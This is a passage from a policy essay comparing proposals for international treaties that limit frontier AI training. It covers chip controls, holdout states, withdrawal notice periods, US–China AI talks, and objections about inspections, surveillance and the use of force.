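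Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests making both bans a condition of certification, so each new member would add to the pressure on states that remain uncertified. If certified states bought a fifth of an uncertified country's exports at first and four-fifths later, the cost of staying uncertified would roughly quadruple, even if the rules stayed the same.

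In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack propose an international organisation that borrows from the regimes for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force's listing of countries with weak money-laundering controls. They think "just a few major players" might be enough to found it, as a few states did with the task force. They also want it to give a voice to affected communities around the world, though the founders would write the first standards.

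An import ban would be harder to apply than a ban on CFCs, because officials cannot test a product for AI. A clothing factory might use an uncertified model to design a shirt, schedule its machines or answer emails. If all of these uses counted, the ban could eventually cover almost everything the factory's country exports, and importing states would be reluctant to enforce it against a large supplier. If only products with AI inside them counted, many countries would lose little by remaining uncertified.

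Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they think needs separate rules. This exclusion would make certification easier for military powers to accept. But a government could keep its certificate while its armed forces trained a model that a civilian company would not be allowed to train.

### A holdout that acquires enough chips

A small group of states cannot be sure that everyone else will join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what the members of an agreement should do if one capable state stays out. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have capped the computation used in training, much as Scher and colleagues propose but at a higher level. He considers the case of a holdout even though he thinks pressure from these countries would probably bring in every country able to train advanced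 AI.

In this scenario, a non-member that had been well behind gets enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Once it finishes, it will be roughly level with the leading members, and no treaty will stop it from going further. The members want enough time to leave the agreement and stay ahead.

Finke takes the limit to be roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a leading training run today. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of a leading AI data centre took about four. He therefore recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice. This notice period is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers studied.

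If the holdout starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May, a member that gives four months' notice on 1 January will be free of the agreement on the day the holdout can start training. A member that discovers the site a month late will be bound until 1 June. If the agreement required 12 months' notice, that member would be bound until the following February, nine months after the holdout was ready.

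Finke acknowledges that members might not need such a short period if they could monitor chips worldwide and detect a holdout's preparations early. His calculation also depends on the limit. At the much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a holdout would not need to build anything on this scale, because 1,000 chips in an existing building could finish the run in 12 days.

The two plans differ on how members should respond to a holdout. Scher and colleagues would let members stop it, by force if necessary, and would require any member to give up its chips before leaving. Finke would let members leave so that they could compete with the holdout. His plan leaves states more sovereignty, and he argues that a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. But under his plan, one holdout could bring the regime down without building a dangerous model, because its construction site alone might make the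 leading members withdraw.

### How many states could break the limits

Many states could train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The necessary chips would cost about $31 million, which most governments could afford, and Oxford researchers counted 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. Training a downloaded model further, using more than 10²³ FLOP, would be easier still, since 100 chips costing about $3 million could do it in 12 days. But a new model just over the limit would probably be no more dangerous than models already in use.

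Far fewer states could build a model more capable than today's best. In a 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent in all other countries. Their sample covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so these shares are approximate. Finke cites an estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of China's.

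Other countries can get closer to training advanced AI by buying chips. In November 2025 the American government allowed two state-linked companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so either company could in principle use its full allowance to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three weeks. Chips also spread through smuggling, and Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably entered China this way.

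A non-member would struggle to replace chips that others refused to sell. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but few other countries could build one within a decade.

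Only the United States and China could clearly train a model beyond today's best. Perhaps ten other states, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, have the money and could find the engineers to try if they could get the chips. That number is a guess, and it would grow if models that anyone can download continued to follow closely behind the best, because a state that starts from one of them avoids most of the cost of training its own. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best overall.

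Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. If someone stole or published a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up), almost any state could run it. An agreement that had needed only a few states to comply could then need nearly all of them within days.

### How the window might close

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later. He helped write the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so his paper is not an independent check on it. He notes that most chips are still in a few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is rising quickly. New techniques may also let developers spread one large training run across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor.

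The computation needed to train a model of a given capability is falling at an uncertain rate. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. An equally capable model would take only 10²⁴ FLOP after about four years at the slower rate, or after little more than one year at the faster rate. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited an estimate of a tenfold fall every two years, which is near the slower end.

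A more capable model would also be hard to withdraw. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a government or company had trained a dangerous model, it could not prove to rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett considers the creation or release of such a model, and progress in training methods, almost impossible to reverse. He thinks the spread of chips would be difficult to reverse, but that a state which had refused inspections could later accept them.

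Politics may become less favourable too. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China could bring in their allies, but Barnett warns that this will be harder if more states align with neither. Kazakhstan is already one such state, as it belongs to both Pax Silica and China's AI organisation. Companies and consumers may also come to depend on AI so heavily that they resist any limit.

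Barnett wants governments to locate existing chips now, build location tracking into new ones and keep chip manufacturing in a few countries. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power remotely. These measures would limit how many states could break an agreement, but they would increase the dependence on foreign technology that many developing countries complain about at the UN. They would also weaken those countries' bargaining position, because a state that cannot obtain chips has no threat comparable to the one China and India had in the ozone talks.

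### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher et al. and Finke both assume that the United States and China would accept limits on their own AI development, but neither country has done so. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set no limit on AI itself.

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the outcomes of their meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The American government said the channel was for communicating about AI incidents and also announced a regular dialogue,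 with the next exchange due by November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's statement referred to an AI dialogue.

Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, reported that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Trump said the two countries should expand their cooperation on AI. They agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations. None of this obliges either government to restrict a training run, declare a data centre or admit an inspector, and it is unclear whether the incident channel is operating yet.

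The meeting also took place during a dispute over new American restrictions on AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists this dispute among several problems that test the improved relationship. Such restrictions help keep chips concentrated, as Barnett recommends, but they also give China reason to suspect that the United States cares more about preserving its lead than about reducing a shared danger. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

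Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical six-stage path to their treaty. In the first stage, the two governments would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. In the second, they would set up secure channels, confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems each year and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only in the third. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the governments have announced none of that stage's disclosures or warnings.

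### Objections and the authors' replies

Distrust between the two leading powers could defeat any of these plans. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, both powers would keep using their own intelligence services and would receive all the information the technical body collected. Satellites can detect clusters of more than about 10,000 chips by their size, heat and power supply. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other.

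But the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because the draft requires the consent of the whole council. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips are also hard to find, and inspectors do not yet have a secure way to tell remotely whether chips are running a model or training one. The proposal would keep inspectors on site until the technology improved and switch off any chips that nobody could verify.

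Halting progress would also mean giving up benefits, perhaps including medical discoveries and economic growth. The draft would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for specialised systems such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Many poor countries have barely begun to use existing models, so they could still gain a great deal from them. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, but consider that loss better than even a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

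Their case therefore depends on how likely one thinks such a catastrophe is. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, so most respondents to that question gave a lower figure. A government that thought the chance was one in a thousand might still want some limits, but it would have much less reason to accept a decades-long halt.

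Inspectors who monitor chips and interview researchers could also help an authoritarian government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think the alternative is worse: a handful of people in one company could control a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and greater transparency as safeguards. Both would depend largely on the governments doing the monitoring, since no outside court or assembly would supervise the council.

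States without a vote would have the strongest complaint, because they could lose access to chips, or have their data centres bombed, under rules that two rivals, the United States and China, had written and could change at any time. The authors reply that the treaty would need both countries in any case, that force would be a last resort, and that stating the consequences openly would deter violations and make abuse less likely. The council would review each use of force afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so either country could veto a finding against itself.

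The legal basis for attacking a non-member is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting beforehand. Many international lawyers reject the use of force against a danger that is not yet imminent. Members could promise not to retaliate against one another for such an attack, but a state outside the treaty would not have made that promise and might have nuclear weapons.

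Trager and colleagues avoid this danger by limiting the penalties to trade. Their plan might work against a country that wants export markets more than unregulated AI, but it would have little effect on a government willing to accept isolation to get a weapon, as North Korea has been.
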